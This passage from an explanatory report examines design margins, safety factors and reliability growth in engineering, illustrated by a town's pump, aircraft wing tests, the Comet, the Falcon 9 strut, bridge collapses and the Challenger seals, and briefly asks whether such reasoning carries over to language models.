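# Design margins and reliability growth in engineered systems, and whether they can be assessed in advance

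## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Reliability engineering studies how often machines, structures and software fail, why they fail, and what their makers can do about it. Its mathematics began with nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers, according to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from NIST, the US standards institute. Those insurers could use past losses to set premiums, but a new design has no record of failures. Somebody has to decide whether to build or buy the system when the drawings are complete and some of the parts may have been tested, but before it has run in its real conditions. *Reliability Growth* (2015), a National Research Council study of US weapons programmes, raises the question of how to assess the reliability of a system "when it only exists in diagrams".

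Engineers draw on records of the design's margins, how quickly the makers of earlier designs found and removed faults, and what those designs cost to build.

### One pump replaces another

Suppose a town's waterworks has used the same model of pump for twelve years, and the manufacturer now offers a larger model that moves twice as much water. No pump of the new size has yet supplied a town.

The manufacturer can show the buyer a calculation that the water will press on the casing with at most 20 bar and that the casing will burst at 30. The difference of 10 bar is the design margin, the amount by which a system's capacity exceeds the demand expected on it, for a stated way of failing. (Dividing 30 by 20 gives the safety factor, 1.5.) *Margins in design* (Brahma, Ferguson and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same definition, the gap between the value a design parameter needs for the product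 to work and the value it actually has. The calculation gives the buyer good reason to think that the casing will hold, provided that the strength figure is right and the pressure does not exceed 20 bar. It does not cover the shaft seal, which has its own margin, though perhaps nobody has calculated it.

The old model's service log is a different kind of evidence. In its first years the old pump failed about once in 4,000 running hours. The manufacturer traced the failures, changed the seal and moved a bearing, and the current version fails about once in 20,000 hours. When a failure rate falls because people find faults in testing or use and remove them, engineers call it reliability growth, and statisticians have models that project it forward. The buyer can see from the log that this manufacturer knows how to fix this kind of pump. It is harder to tell whether the larger model will start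 at the old pump's early failure rate, its present rate or some other rate.

The first pumps of the old design cost 90,000 euros each to build, and recent ones cost 50,000. A fall in unit cost as a factory makes more units of the same design is called a learning curve. It helps the buyer guess what later copies of the new pump will cost. It may also be a sign of good workmanship, since a foundry that scraps fewer castings has lower costs and probably ships fewer bad ones. But the manufacturer could also have saved the money by thinning the casing, which would have reduced the design margin.

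### Failures, and how to count them

NASA's glossary for safety engineers defines a failure as the inability of a system or part to perform its required function within specified limits. By this definition, a pump that still turns but delivers half its flow has failed if the contract requires full flow. NIST leaves the reliability engineer and the customer to decide what counts as a failure in a given study.

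A failure mode is a way in which a system can fail, whatever the reason, such as a casing bursting, a seal leaking or a shaft seizing. NASA's glossary distinguishes the mode from the failure cause, which is the underlying defect, and from the failure mechanism, which is the process of degradation that leads from the cause to the mode. If the designers chose a soft seal for gritty water, that choice is the cause, the slow abrasion of the seal is the mechanism, and the leak is the mode.

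The failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour, mile, flight or other unit of use. NIST gives an exact version for items that nobody repairs. Let $F(t)$ be the share of a population that has failed by age $t$, and $f(t)$ the speed at which that share is growing. The failure rate at age $t$ is then

$$h(t) = \frac{f(t)}{1 - F(t)}$$

so that only the survivors count. Strictly, NIST reserves the term for such items and speaks of a "rate of occurrence of failures" where a system goes back into service after each repair, as the town's pumps do. Everyday engineering usage covers both.

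For a system that works in separate attempts, such as a rocket or an airbag, the probability of failure per use is a more natural measure. If the failure rate is constant at $\lambda$ failures per hour, the probability of at least one failure in $t$ hours is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$. A pump that fails on average once in 20,000 hours therefore has about a 0.5% chance of failing in a run of 100 hours, and about a 33% chance of failing in a year of 8,000 hours. At the old pump's early rate of one failure in 4,000 hours, the chance of failure in a year is 86%. The buyer of the larger model needs to know which of these two rates to plan for.

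The old pump is the predecessor of the new one, meaning an earlier system whose record people use as evidence about a later one. Heritage means the parts, software or design features that the new system carries over. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett contrast two American rockets in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. Engineers developed Delta from an earlier vehicle, Thor, and replaced the Thor components that had proved unreliable, whereas they designed Atlas from scratch. Heritage is a matter of degree, and it depends on duty as well as on parts. If the larger pump keeps the old seal but turns its shaft faster, the twelve years of evidence about the seal come from a less demanding duty.

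In this report, the design stage is the period before the complete system has operated in its real conditions. It includes bench tests of single parts and even laboratory runs of the whole machine. The National Research Council uses the phrase more narrowly, for the work before testing. This definition includes tests because they can differ a good deal from use. According to the Council, operators in developmental tests of US weapons generally know the sequence of events in advance, and the people who will later use and maintain the equipment often take no part.

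### Early-life, random and wear-out failures

Failures also differ by the age of the product. If an engineer plots the failure rate of a large batch of identical products against their age, the curve usually looks like the outline of a bathtub, high at both ends and flat in the middle.

The failure rate starts high because of early-life failures. Some units leave the factory with a defect, such as a cracked bearing, and fail soon after being put under load. As these units drop out, the failure rate among the rest falls. IEEE's *Early Life*, a reference page on electronic components, attributes these failures to defects from processing, assembly or handling, not to accumulated wear. According to NIST, the early-life period lasts several weeks to a few months.

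Failures in the flat middle of the curve are random. A branch that gets past the intake screen and jams the impeller could just as easily have done so a year earlier. During this period, a pump that has survived five years is no more likely to survive the next month than one that has survived a single year. Once materials have degraded with use, wear-out failures begin and the failure rate climbs.

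In a worked example from NIST, the lifetimes of car fuel pumps follow a Weibull distribution, a standard formula in which the share failed by age $t$ is $F(t) = 1 - e^{-(t/\alpha)^{\gamma}}$. The scale $\alpha$ is 8,000 hours. The shape $\gamma$ is 1.5, and any value above 1 means that the failure rate rises with age. At 800 hours of driving a year, about 30% of the pumps fail within five years. By the same formula, about 3% of new pumps fail in their first year, while about 10% of those still working at the start of the fifth year fail during it. A one-year trial would therefore greatly underestimate how often the pumps fail in later years.

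The bathtub curve describes a population rather than the failure rate of any single item, as a trade article in HotWire, a monthly on reliability, points out. The falling left-hand side of the curve is also different from reliability growth, although both are early declines in failure rate. The curve falls because weak units drop out while the design stays the same, whereas reliability growth happens when engineers change the design or the way people operate it. For example, running every new pump for a week at the factory would catch many of the cracked bearings but could leave a mistake in the drawings uncorrected.

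### Design faults and manufacturing defects

That mistake in the drawings is a design fault, and every copy of the product shares it. A manufacturing defect, such as a bubble in one casting, is present in only some copies. NASA's list of failure causes covers both, since it includes defects in design, process and quality.

The distinction matters most when a buyer relies on spares. Suppose the town installs two of the larger pumps, one as a standby, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing during a flood because of a manufacturing defect. If the defects occur independently, both pumps fail in one flood out of 10,000. This calculation doesn't apply to a design fault, which both pumps share. If the shaft shakes loose at the speed needed during a flood, the standby will fail too, so it adds almost no protection.

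A shared fault can still stay hidden in every copy for years, until the conditions that trigger it occur. So a large number of trouble-free copies is weaker evidence than it seems if all of them have been used under the same mild conditions.

### Known, underappreciated and unknown risks

Before the larger pump goes into service, its engineers will list what could go wrong and how probable each item is. A risk is known if it is on the list with a realistic probability. Seal wear is a known risk, since the old pump's log shows how long seals last.

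An underappreciated risk is one that has been identified but assigned far too low a probability. Benjamin and colleagues give the loss of the space shuttle Columbia as an example. Insulating foam from the external tank struck the leading edge of the wing and punctured it, and hot plasma entered through the hole on re-entry. Engineers already knew that foam could damage the orbiter, but they had misjudged how badly, partly because nobody had adequately checked the damage models over the full range of flight conditions.

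An unknown risk is missing from the list. Wortman and Kee (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety*, describe one at the South Texas nuclear plant, where an electrical fault shut down a reactor in December 1995. Its 57 control rods, which stop the chain reaction, dropped into the core, but three stopped about six steps above the bottom, each step being less than half an inch. All three were in fuel assemblies of a new design. The rods had passed their usual test after refuelling, but that test timed each rod only from its release until it began to brake, and these three stopped later in the fall. Investigators concluded that assemblies that had already spent a cycle under radiation were becoming liable to buckle, which nobody had known this type of fuel could do. The vendor later modified the fuel to correct the design fault. The incident did no harm because the rods had enough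 margin to keep the reactor shut down even with three not fully inserted. A margin can thus cover a failure that nobody foresaw, as long as that margin happens to be the one the failure reduces.

NASA's *Understanding Risk* (2024), a training presentation, writes the total as a sum:

$$\text{aggregate risk} = \sum \text{individual risk scenarios} + \text{unknown and underappreciated risk}$$

Engineers can estimate the first term by probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which lists accident sequences and adds up their probabilities. Sources disagree about whether the second can be estimated. NASA's new risk management handbook (2025) treats historical experience as a guide to its size. Wortman and Kee argue that a PRA cannot include a failure mode nobody has discovered, and that the probability of events that depend on its discovery is impossible to quantify. They would have engineers rely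 on margin and several layers of protection. The two positions are partly compatible. History might show how often new pumps in general have failed in unexpected ways, and an insurer could use that rate, but the engineer in charge of a particular new pump would still not know which unexpected failure to prepare for. The rate is also useful only if the new pump is comparable to the earlier ones. McCormick, Graydon and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty*, warn of this problem in emerging kinds of aviation, where novelty may hide dangers that nobody knows to look for.

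### The three questions

The town's decision raises two of the questions that matter for any new design. What do records of margins, fault removal and cost predict about its failures? And can anyone judge its margins at the design stage, when every figure for capacity and demand is still a calculation or the result of a partial test?

The last question is whether the waterworks' reasoning about its next pump also holds for learned systems, such as language models. The behaviour of these systems comes from training on data, not from rules that a designer wrote. Their developers also have earlier models, test results and records of faults removed. But a design margin exists only for a stated way of failing, and nobody can list in advance all the ways a learned system may fail.

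## Design margins and the failures they cover

The larger pump's casing has a nominal strength of 30 bar and a nominal working pressure of 20 bar, which gives a safety factor of 1.5. In practice both vary, because castings differ in strength and the pressure in a town's mains surges when somebody shuts a valve too fast. How much protection the factor gives depends on how widely strength and pressure vary.

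### One safety factor, two chances of bursting

Structural engineers bring this variation in through the reliability index, usually written $\beta$. Let $C$ be the casing's capacity and $D$ the demand on it, here the highest pressure that the pump meets in its working life. Each has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how far individual values typically lie from the mean. Then

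$$\beta = \frac{\mu_C - \mu_D}{\sqrt{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_D^2}}$$

The numerator is the average design margin. If capacity and demand vary independently, the denominator is the standard deviation of that margin, so $\beta$ is the number of standard deviations between the average margin and zero, below which a pump bursts. If both are also normally distributed, the probability of a burst is the share of a normal distribution more than $\beta$ standard deviations below its average.

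Suppose one town has steady mains and a foundry that makes consistent castings, while another has violent surges and uneven castings. The averages are the same in both.

| | Steady town | Surging town |
|---|---|---|
| Mean strength and mean peak pressure | 30 and 20 bar | 30 and 20 bar |
| Standard deviations | 3 and 2 bar | 6 and 4 bar |
| Safety factor | 30/20 = 1.5 | 30/20 = 1.5 |
| Reliability index | 10/√13 = 2.77 | 10/√52 = 1.39 |
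| Chance of a burst | about 0.3% | about 8% |

The pump is about thirty times as likely to burst in the surging town, and the safety factor gives no hint of it. (US weapons laboratories use a related ratio, margin divided by uncertainty, when they certify nuclear warheads.)

An engineer can fix much of this by choosing more carefully which numbers to divide. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, by Clausen and Cantwell, describes a common method for buildings. The engineer takes a pessimistic strength, such as one that 95% of parts exceed, and a pessimistic load, such as one that only 5% of loads exceed. She multiplies the load by one safety factor, divides the strength by another, and accepts the design if the resulting strength is at least as large as the resulting load. In the steady town, the pessimistic figures are 25.1 bar for strength and 23.3 bar for pressure, so the casing passes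 if the product of the two factors is no more than 1.08. In the surging town, they are 20.1 and 26.6 bar, so the casing fails the check even without safety factors.

A safety factor means little without knowing what it multiplies. Aircraft rules apply a factor of 1.5 to the limit load, the highest load engineers expect in normal service, which is stricter than applying the same factor to an average load.

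The shortage of data about extremes is one obstacle to dropping the factors and designing for a small probability of failure instead. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, notes that strength measurements are often too few to show which of several similar curves the strength follows. The curves agree in the middle but differ in the tails, where the failures are. In the steady town, replacing the normal curve with the lognormal, a slightly lopsided bell, lowers the chance of a burst only from 0.28% to 0.20%. But if both standard deviations were half as large, the normal curve would give one burst in 69 million pumps and the lognormal one in 208 million, and no foundry is going to test enough casings to find out which is right.

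Brahma and colleagues trace the factor of 1.5 used for aircraft to the engineer Shanley, who had the task of rationalising the US civil airworthiness rules in 1932. Shanley said the number was not "sacred". He arrived at it by looking at the properties of earlier aircraft with "good service records". The factor is therefore partly based on those aircraft, and there is less reason to trust it for a design that differs a lot from them.

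### Margins that nobody added up

Some of the casing's 10 bar margin may not be for safety. The manufacturer could be keeping part of it for a planned high-pressure version, and part could be accidental, if the foundry had no mould for a thinner wall. Only a safety margin is meant to protect the user from the uncertainties of use. A reserve for later design changes saves the designers rework, and unintended overdesign has no planned purpose, although it may turn out to be useful.

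In *Design margins in industrial practice* (2020), Eckert, Isaksson and colleagues found all of these at the truck maker Volvo, where they interviewed engineers between 2013 and 2018. The people who write the requirements add safety margins because they cannot control what owners do with a truck. One engineer guessed that 5% or 10% of customers do "rare things with the truck that we cannot imagine internally". A new wiring harness had about a third of its connection slots left empty for hybrid trucks in a later generation. A truck that needed a 63 cm cooling fan would get a 68 cm one, because that was the next suitable size.

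These margins accumulate because the people adding them do not see one another's. Designers at Volvo receive a target that already includes a safety margin, with no explanation of the reasoning behind it. They then add their own margin because they know from experience that neighbouring parts tend to get heavier before the design is finished. "You are more or less stupid if you don't perform overdesign initially", one of them told the researchers. Suppliers may also have added margin to their parts, and according to Brahma and colleagues they do not always disclose how much. If a requirements writer, a designer and a supplier each add 20%, the part ends up with 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 1.73, times the capacity it needs.

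Eckert and Isaksson's *Safety Margins and Design Margins* (2017) describes the same risk of duplication in trucks and jet engine components. For *Managing uncertainty through margins* (2026), Brahma, Eckert and colleagues interviewed 11 experienced engineers and managers at an aerospace component maker. They found that the company relied on inherited practice and unwritten knowledge, which they think may contribute to stacking. In a hospital that Jones, Eckert and Gericke studied, excessive margins had left the boilers with more capacity than the building needed. People had probably added these margins out of habit. All of this evidence comes from interviews and case studies in a handful of organisations. It shows that stacking happens but gives little idea of how large the hidden surplus usually is.

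A hidden surplus adds weight and cost, and using it up can be dangerous. *Design margins* (2019), an earlier paper from the same research group, divides a margin into a buffer, which covers uncertainty, and an excess, which is spare. When a truck needs more cooling, Volvo's designers first try to run their existing pump faster, because a new casting takes a long time to obtain. The pump's walls, joints and seals must be able to take the higher pressure, and the change is safe only if the strength it uses up is excess rather than a buffer that somebody else relies on. NASA's managers made a mistake of this kind with the booster seals of the space shuttle Challenger, when they counted as margin the part of the seals that hot gas had not yet eroded.

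### Predicting where a wing will break

Engineers can predict a margin very accurately when they know the failure mode and have long experience with the materials. The clearest evidence comes from static tests of aircraft wings. The manufacturer mounts an airframe in a rig and bends the wings upward, first to limit load and then towards ultimate load, which is 1.5 times limit load. Sometimes the manufacturer keeps increasing the load until the wings break.

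Boeing broke the wings of its 777 in a load test on 14 January 1995. According to *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995*, Boeing's caption to its film of the test, the wings had to hold 150% of the maximum expected load for four seconds, and they broke at 154%. Aviation Week reported that each wing bent about 25 feet and broke where Boeing had forecast.

The Airbus A380 did less well in a February 2006 test, when its wings broke just short of the target of 1.5 times limit load. Both cracked at the same moment, between the engines, with the tips more than 24 feet above their normal position. HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests* (2006) quotes an Airbus executive, Alain Garcia, who placed the rupture between 1.45 and 1.5 times limit load, and gives the shortfall as 3.3%. AVweb's *Is The A380 Ready For Prime Time?* reports a fracture at 145% of limit load, which is consistent with that shortfall because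 1.45 is 3.3% less than 1.5.

This was an excellent prediction by the standard of most engineering forecasts. Garcia said the computer model had shown "no margin at ultimate load", because a weight-saving programme had trimmed the wing until it would only just pass. The model therefore predicted that the wing would break at about 1.5, an error of about 3%, which AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) also reports. But the wing was weaker than predicted, and the designers had left no room for error. If they had aimed for 1.56, the wing would have passed despite the same 3.3% error.

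Airbus expected to make only small changes, and the European and US authorities certified the aircraft that December. The wing could still carry nearly 1.5 times the highest load expected in service. That expected load also depends on other equipment. Bray explains in *Supersize Wings* that the A380 moves its control surfaces to reduce the loads from manoeuvres and turbulent air, and pumps fuel outward along the wings after take-off to reduce fatigue. These measures cut the wing's weight by more than two and a half tonnes. A ground test of the wing's strength cannot show whether the control system will keep the load down in a storm.

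Predictions have gone further wrong with newer materials. Lockheed built a full-scale section of a transport aircraft's wing box, with graphite-epoxy covers and spars, and loaded it in bending and twisting together. Griffin's *Structural Testing of the Technology Integration Box Beam* reports that it failed at 125% of limit load, a sixth below its 150% target. Boeing's 787, which also has composite wings, failed an early wing test. According to Aerospace Testing International, engineers had to reinforce 34 places where the wing joins the body before the aircraft passed its 150% test in March 2010. These four cases are too few to give an error rate and are not a random sample, but they fit the idea that a calculated margin is most trustworthy when engineers have already broken many similar structures.

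### A strong fuselage that wore out

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner to enter service, had ample static strength. According to the British court of inquiry into its accidents, the designers had aimed for a cabin that could hold two and a half times its working pressure, when the rules required two. Two Comets still broke up in the air, in January and April 1954, because of fatigue, the growth of cracks under loads that are far too small to break the metal in a single application but recur on every flight.

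The designers had considered fatigue and tested for it. According to TU Delft's *Safety Philosophies* (2018), a lecture transcript, the fuselage lasted about 16,000 simulated flights in the makers' full-scale test, while the aircraft that crashed had each made about 1,000 flights.

Much of the difference came from the order of the tests. The makers had put the same piece of fuselage through an overload test, to prove its static strength, before the fatigue test. The high pressure permanently stretched the metal at the most heavily stressed spots, around the window openings. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal squeezed those spots, which held back cracks in the fatigue test. The aircraft that carried passengers lacked this protection, and when investigators repeated the test on a Comet taken from service, it failed after about 3,000 flights.

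So testing one margin had made the evidence about another unreliable. Static strength was relevant to fatigue, because a thicker skin would have lowered the stress and slowed the cracks. But nobody could calculate the fatigue life from the static safety factor alone, because the factor compares strength with a single large load and leaves out the number of flights.

Fatigue needs its own margin, measured in lifetimes. Hansson notes that a safety factor can be a ratio of lives instead of loads. Boeing applied such a factor to the 777. Besides breaking the wings, it put the aircraft through 120,000 cycles, or three design lifetimes, in a fatigue test that Boeing's *777 Quality Information* says ended in 1997. Judging by the Comet's record, a factor of three is not generous, because even the retested aircraft, whose life had not been extended by an overload, lasted about three times as long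 as the two that crashed. Engineers therefore also try to make structures "fail safe", meaning that after a part fails, the structure is still strong enough to fly unrepaired for some time.

### The Falcon 9 strut

The Comet's designers had a good margin against a different failure mode from the one that occurred. In the next case, the load acted on the part that was supposed to have the margin.

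On 28 June 2015 a Falcon 9 rocket carrying cargo to the International Space Station broke up a little over two minutes after launch. That July, SpaceX, which built the rocket, attributed the failure to a steel strut that held down a helium bottle inside the second stage's oxygen tank. The strut was rated for 10,000 pounds of force, but the company believed it broke at about 2,000. The bottle came loose, helium escaped, and the tank burst from the pressure. SpaceX tested a large number of struts and found a few that failed far below their rating. It considered a material defect the most probable cause.

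NASA's own team reviewed the accident, and the agency published a summary in 2018. The team agreed that a material defect was a credible cause but would not call it the most probable one. Its main technical finding was a design error. SpaceX had used an industrial-grade casting instead of an aerospace-grade one for the end of the strut, in a critical place and at liquid-oxygen temperature. According to the team, SpaceX had not adequately screened or load-tested the casting, and had disregarded the manufacturer's advice to allow a safety factor of 4 for such a part.

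On paper, a strut rated at five times its load already meets a factor of 4. SpaceX and NASA seem to disagree about how far that rating could be trusted for that casting in those conditions. In SpaceX's account, the rating was right for the design but wrong for a few defective struts, so the remedy is to test every strut and find a better supplier. In NASA's account, SpaceX had never properly established the rating for this use, so every strut was suspect, including those that had flown without trouble on every earlier Falcon 9. NASA's account is more worrying for someone judging a new rocket, because a company that accepts one rating without adequate tests may have accepted others. In both accounts, the safety factor of 5 was calculated from a false rating.

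### Dangers without a probability

Doorn and Hansson, in *Should Probabilistic Design Replace Safety Factors?* (2011), argue that engineers need both safety factors and probabilistic methods. They defend safety factors as a guard against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. Probabilities help engineers set priorities and compare safety measures, but Doorn and Hansson think it unwise in most applications to treat a calculated probability as the objective chance of failure.

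Hansson's earlier paper lists five sources of failure that the factors are supposed to cover, taken from standard accounts of structural mechanics: higher loads than foreseen, worse materials than foreseen, an imperfect theory of the failure mechanism, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Engineers can often describe loads and materials with probabilities, at least away from the extremes. The other three are mistakes in the theory or in how people apply it. Hansson argues that it is hard to see how a calculation could include an accurate correction for the chance that it is itself wrong. A crude factor applied at the end needs no such correction. Clausen and Cantwell compare it to the rule that a driver should stay three seconds behind the car in front, which helps even if the driver knows nothing about the distribution of reaction times.

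This argument is good, but the protection is less general than it suggests. Suppose something in the new town's water slowly corrodes the pump's casing in a way no engineer has seen before. The 10 bar margin will still help, because corrosion lowers the bursting pressure, which is the quantity that has the margin. But if the pump's electronic controller freezes, even a casing ten times as strong would make no difference. In general, a margin helps with an unforeseen cause only if the cause acts through the quantity that has the margin and its effect is smaller than the margin.

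The three stuck control rods at the South Texas reactor meet both conditions. They reduced the reactor's stopping power, which had a margin, and reduced it only slightly because, as Wortman and Kee explain, the last few steps of a rod's travel contribute very little to it. If the rods had stuck halfway down, the same margin might not have been enough. On the Comet, the unforeseen effect reduced the number of flights the aircraft could survive, where the real margin was far smaller than the test suggested. The Falcon strut had a margin in strength, which was the quantity affected, but the shortfall was larger than the margin.

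These limits suggest why engineers add layers of protection as well as margin. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a plan for an unsinkable ship, where a risk analysis puts the chance of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save. He thinks a good engineer would keep the lifeboats, because the analysis may be wrong. Lifeboats are useful whether the ship sinks from an iceberg, a fire or a bad weld, while a thicker hull helps only with dangers that have to get through it.

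### Mistakes larger than the margin

Human error is the most doubtful item on Hansson's list. Engineers use the term gross error for a mistake well outside ordinary variation, such as a misplaced decimal point, a forgotten load or a missing bolt. In a 1976 study, Matousek and Schneider of ETH Zurich examined about 800 cases of structural damage and traced most of them to human error. If safety factors protect against human error, it seems odd that it causes so many failures.

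The steady town's pump shows how this can happen. Suppose one design in 200 contains a mistake that halves the strength of the casing, from 30 bar to 15, and leaves the spread unchanged. The probability of a burst is 0.28% for the sound designs and about 92% for the faulty ones. Over all designs it is about 0.73%, and more than 60% of the bursts come from the mistake.

Suppose the manufacturer now raises the safety factor from 1.5 to 1.8 by strengthening the casing, so that a sound one bursts at 36 bar on average and a faulty one at 18. The chance that a sound design bursts falls to about 1 in 220,000. The faulty ones still burst 71% of the time, and the overall chance of a burst is about 0.36%. This is half the earlier risk, but nearly every remaining failure comes from gross error, and raising the factor further would be an expensive way to prevent these failures. Having a second engineer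 check the drawings would probably prevent more of them for less money. The reliability index does not help here either if the engineer calculates it only from the spread of sound castings, because that leaves out gross error.

Hansson is right about small mistakes, though. An error that reduces the casing's strength by 10% leaves it able to withstand 27 bar against an average peak of 20, and the owner will probably never find out. A survey like Matousek and Schneider's could count only structures that suffered damage, so it can't show how many mistakes did no damage because of safety factors.

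## How past success can shrink the margin of the next design

Past success helped Shanley to set the aircraft factor of 1.5, but it can also persuade engineers to cut a margin. With the town's pump, this could happen in four steps:

1. No casing has burst in twelve years, so the manufacturer concludes that the casings are stronger than they need to be.
2. The manufacturer gives the larger model a thinner wall, which saves metal.
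3. The old wall also kept the casing stiff, although nobody had chosen its thickness for that reason. The thinner casing vibrates at full speed, and the vibration cracks the pipe joints.
4. The service log gave no warning, because the old casings never vibrated enough to crack a joint.

A series of designs can have a good record right up to the first failure. Suppose engineers build each bridge longer than the last and always keep a safety factor of 2 against heavy traffic. Nobody calculates the safety factor against wind, which falls with the square of the span. If it is 8 at 1,000 feet, it is 3.6 at 1,500 feet and 2 at 2,000 feet, and all these bridges stand. At 3,000 feet it is 0.9, and the bridge falls. No bridge had failed in wind before, but anyone who had measured how much the earlier ones moved in the wind would have seen that the margin was shrinking.

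### Sibly and Walker's bridges

The civil engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker described this pattern in *Structural accidents and their causes* (1977). Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle* reports that they examined 143 accidents and identified a series of major collapses, each involving an accepted type of bridge.

| Bridge | Year | Type | How it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, UK | 1847 | Cast-iron girders with wrought-iron ties | The girders buckled sideways |
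| Tay, UK | 1879 | Truss | The design allowed too little for wind |
| Quebec, Canada | 1907 | Cantilever | Members in compression buckled during construction |
| Tacoma Narrows, US | 1940 | Suspension | Wind set the deck moving |
| Milford Haven, UK, and West Gate, Australia | 1970 | Steel box girder | Steel plates buckled during construction |

Sibly and Walker concluded that the engineers had made the bridges as strong as accepted methods required. The bridges fell because of "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". An effect that had mattered little in the early, smaller bridges became decisive as engineers built larger bridges of the same type. By then the profession had forgotten what its design methods were based on and when they stopped being valid.

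One example is the Dee Bridge, the longest of its type at almost 100 feet. Its designers counted on the iron ties for reserve strength, but the ties put extra compression and bending into the girders. According to Henry Petroski, an engineer at Duke University, writing in American Scientist (2004), the government's railway inspector approved the bridge in 1846 even though he disliked this kind of girder. A historian whom Petroski quotes says the inspector "virtually admitted" approving it because so many others seemed to be working.

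Sibly and Walker also found that signs of the new behaviour had appeared before each collapse, so the fourth step in the pump example is too strong as a general rule. The earlier bridges had given warnings through odd movements and distortions, which a count of collapses leaves out.

The gaps between the dates in the table are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. Sibly and Walker offered this interval of about 30 years only as "a point for discussion". They thought it might be coincidence, or the time in which one generation of engineers loses touch with the next.

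In 1993 Petroski used this interval to suggest that the next major failure might come around 2000, most likely in a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from straight cables running directly to the towers. He explains in an article for the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2006) that designers first intended this type for spans of up to 1,200 feet. By the 1990s spans were approaching 3,000 feet, and many of the bridges had cables that shook unexpectedly in wind and rain.

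By 2004 no completed cable-stayed bridge had collapsed in the dramatic way Petroski had in mind, so he counted two footbridges instead. The Passerelle Solferino in Paris closed on its opening day in 1999, and London's Millennium Bridge closed three days after it opened in June 2000. Both swayed alarmingly from side to side. People push a little sideways as they walk, at half the frequency of their footsteps, and footbridge designers had allowed only for the vertical force. When the decks began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made the movement worse. Before the Paris bridge opened, testers had 150 people dance on it to a beat.

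### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

Wind destroyed several suspension bridges in the early nineteenth century. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied those failures and gave his own decks stiffening trusses and diagonal stay cables to hold them still. Bridges like his were so steady that later engineers lost sight of the danger. According to *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, a history by Washington State's transport department, the best designers of the 1930s blamed the early collapses on heavy traffic and poor workmanship, and thought stiffening trusses had almost nothing to do with wind. They stopped using stay cables, and some later left out the trusses too.

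At Tacoma, the engineer Clark Eldridge had designed a truss 25 feet deep to stiffen the deck. Leon Moisseiff, a consultant, replaced it with a solid girder 8 feet deep, to save money and make the bridge look more slender. American Heritage's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Falling Down* reports that the old rule of thumb was to keep the span at no more than 150 times the depth of the stiffening. The span was 112 times the depth in Eldridge's design and 350 times in Moisseiff's. The state's chief engineer objected, but the federal agency paying for most of the bridge sided with Moisseiff. For a given amount of steel in its top and bottom edges, a girder's resistance to bending rises with the square of its depth, so a girder 8 feet deep would have about a tenth of the resistance of one 25 feet deep.

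Moisseiff had a precedent for the shallow deck. Brady writes that the George Washington Bridge in New York, which opened in 1931, had a similar ratio of span to depth, though Griggs (2022) disagrees and says that no bridge before Tacoma had a ratio above 84. But the shallow deck in New York had much more weight and width to steady it, and Moisseiff reduced both at Tacoma. The New York deck weighed 31,000 pounds per foot, against less than 6,000 at Tacoma, and was more than twice as wide in proportion to its span.

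Sibly and Walker also mention recent warnings, including small undulations on the Golden Gate Bridge and potentially destructive ones on the Thousand Islands Bridge. Engineers fitted extra cables to several 1930s bridges but could not agree on where to attach them because they did not fully understand the movement.

On 7 November 1940, four months after the Tacoma bridge opened, its deck was rippling up and down in a wind of 42 miles per hour. Shortly after 10 a.m. a band on the north cable slipped at mid-span, and the deck began to twist. The twisting changed the flow of air around the deck so that the wind fed more energy into the twisting, which engineers call torsional flutter. The movement grew until the centre of the bridge broke up and fell into the water.

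Physics Today's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge Collapse* reports that later authors have rejected the explanation often given in physics textbooks, that the bridge collapsed from resonance because the wind happened to push at its natural frequency. According to Structure magazine, swirls of air shed at a regular rhythm probably caused the bridge's everyday rippling, but not its collapse. Specialists still argue about the details.

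Moisseiff's design fully conformed to the accepted theory of the time. Bridge engineers who later studied Eldridge's design, which had a deeper truss, told WSDOT that a bridge built to it would still be standing.

### The Challenger seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters, and hot gas leaked out. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, wrote an appendix to its report.

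On some earlier flights, gas had eaten into the rubber sealing rings (erosion) or leaked past them (blow-by). The damage varied from joint to joint and flight to flight, and nobody understood why. Feynman recounts in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that officials deciding whether Challenger was safe to launch considered an earlier flight, 51-C, on which erosion had reached a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when the cut in it was a full radius deep, so the officials claimed "a safety factor of three".

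Feynman answered by comparing the seals to a bridge designed to carry a certain load without cracking, and built from materials that could take three times as much. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The seals, likewise, were not supposed to erode at all. The officials had calculated their safety factor by dividing by the damage from a malfunction they could not explain, rather than by an expected load, and that damage might be three times as bad on the next flight.

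They also had a mathematical model of the erosion, but it was a curve fitted to data on a similar material. In the model, erosion rose with the 0.58 power of the heat reaching the rubber, an exponent chosen because it gave the closest fit. Some measurements were twice as high as the curve and others half as high. This scatter alone could turn an erosion of a third of the radius into two thirds, and reduce the supposed safety factor of 3 to 1.5. The strength of the gas jet was also uncertain, since it depended on holes in the putty that protected the joint.

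Even a perfect model of erosion would have covered only one way the seal could fail. Feynman points out that blow-by showed a ring could leak with little or no erosion. On the morning of the launch, the cold had stiffened the rubber, so it could not spring back fast enough to close the joint. The experiment with the cut ring could not have revealed this kind of failure.

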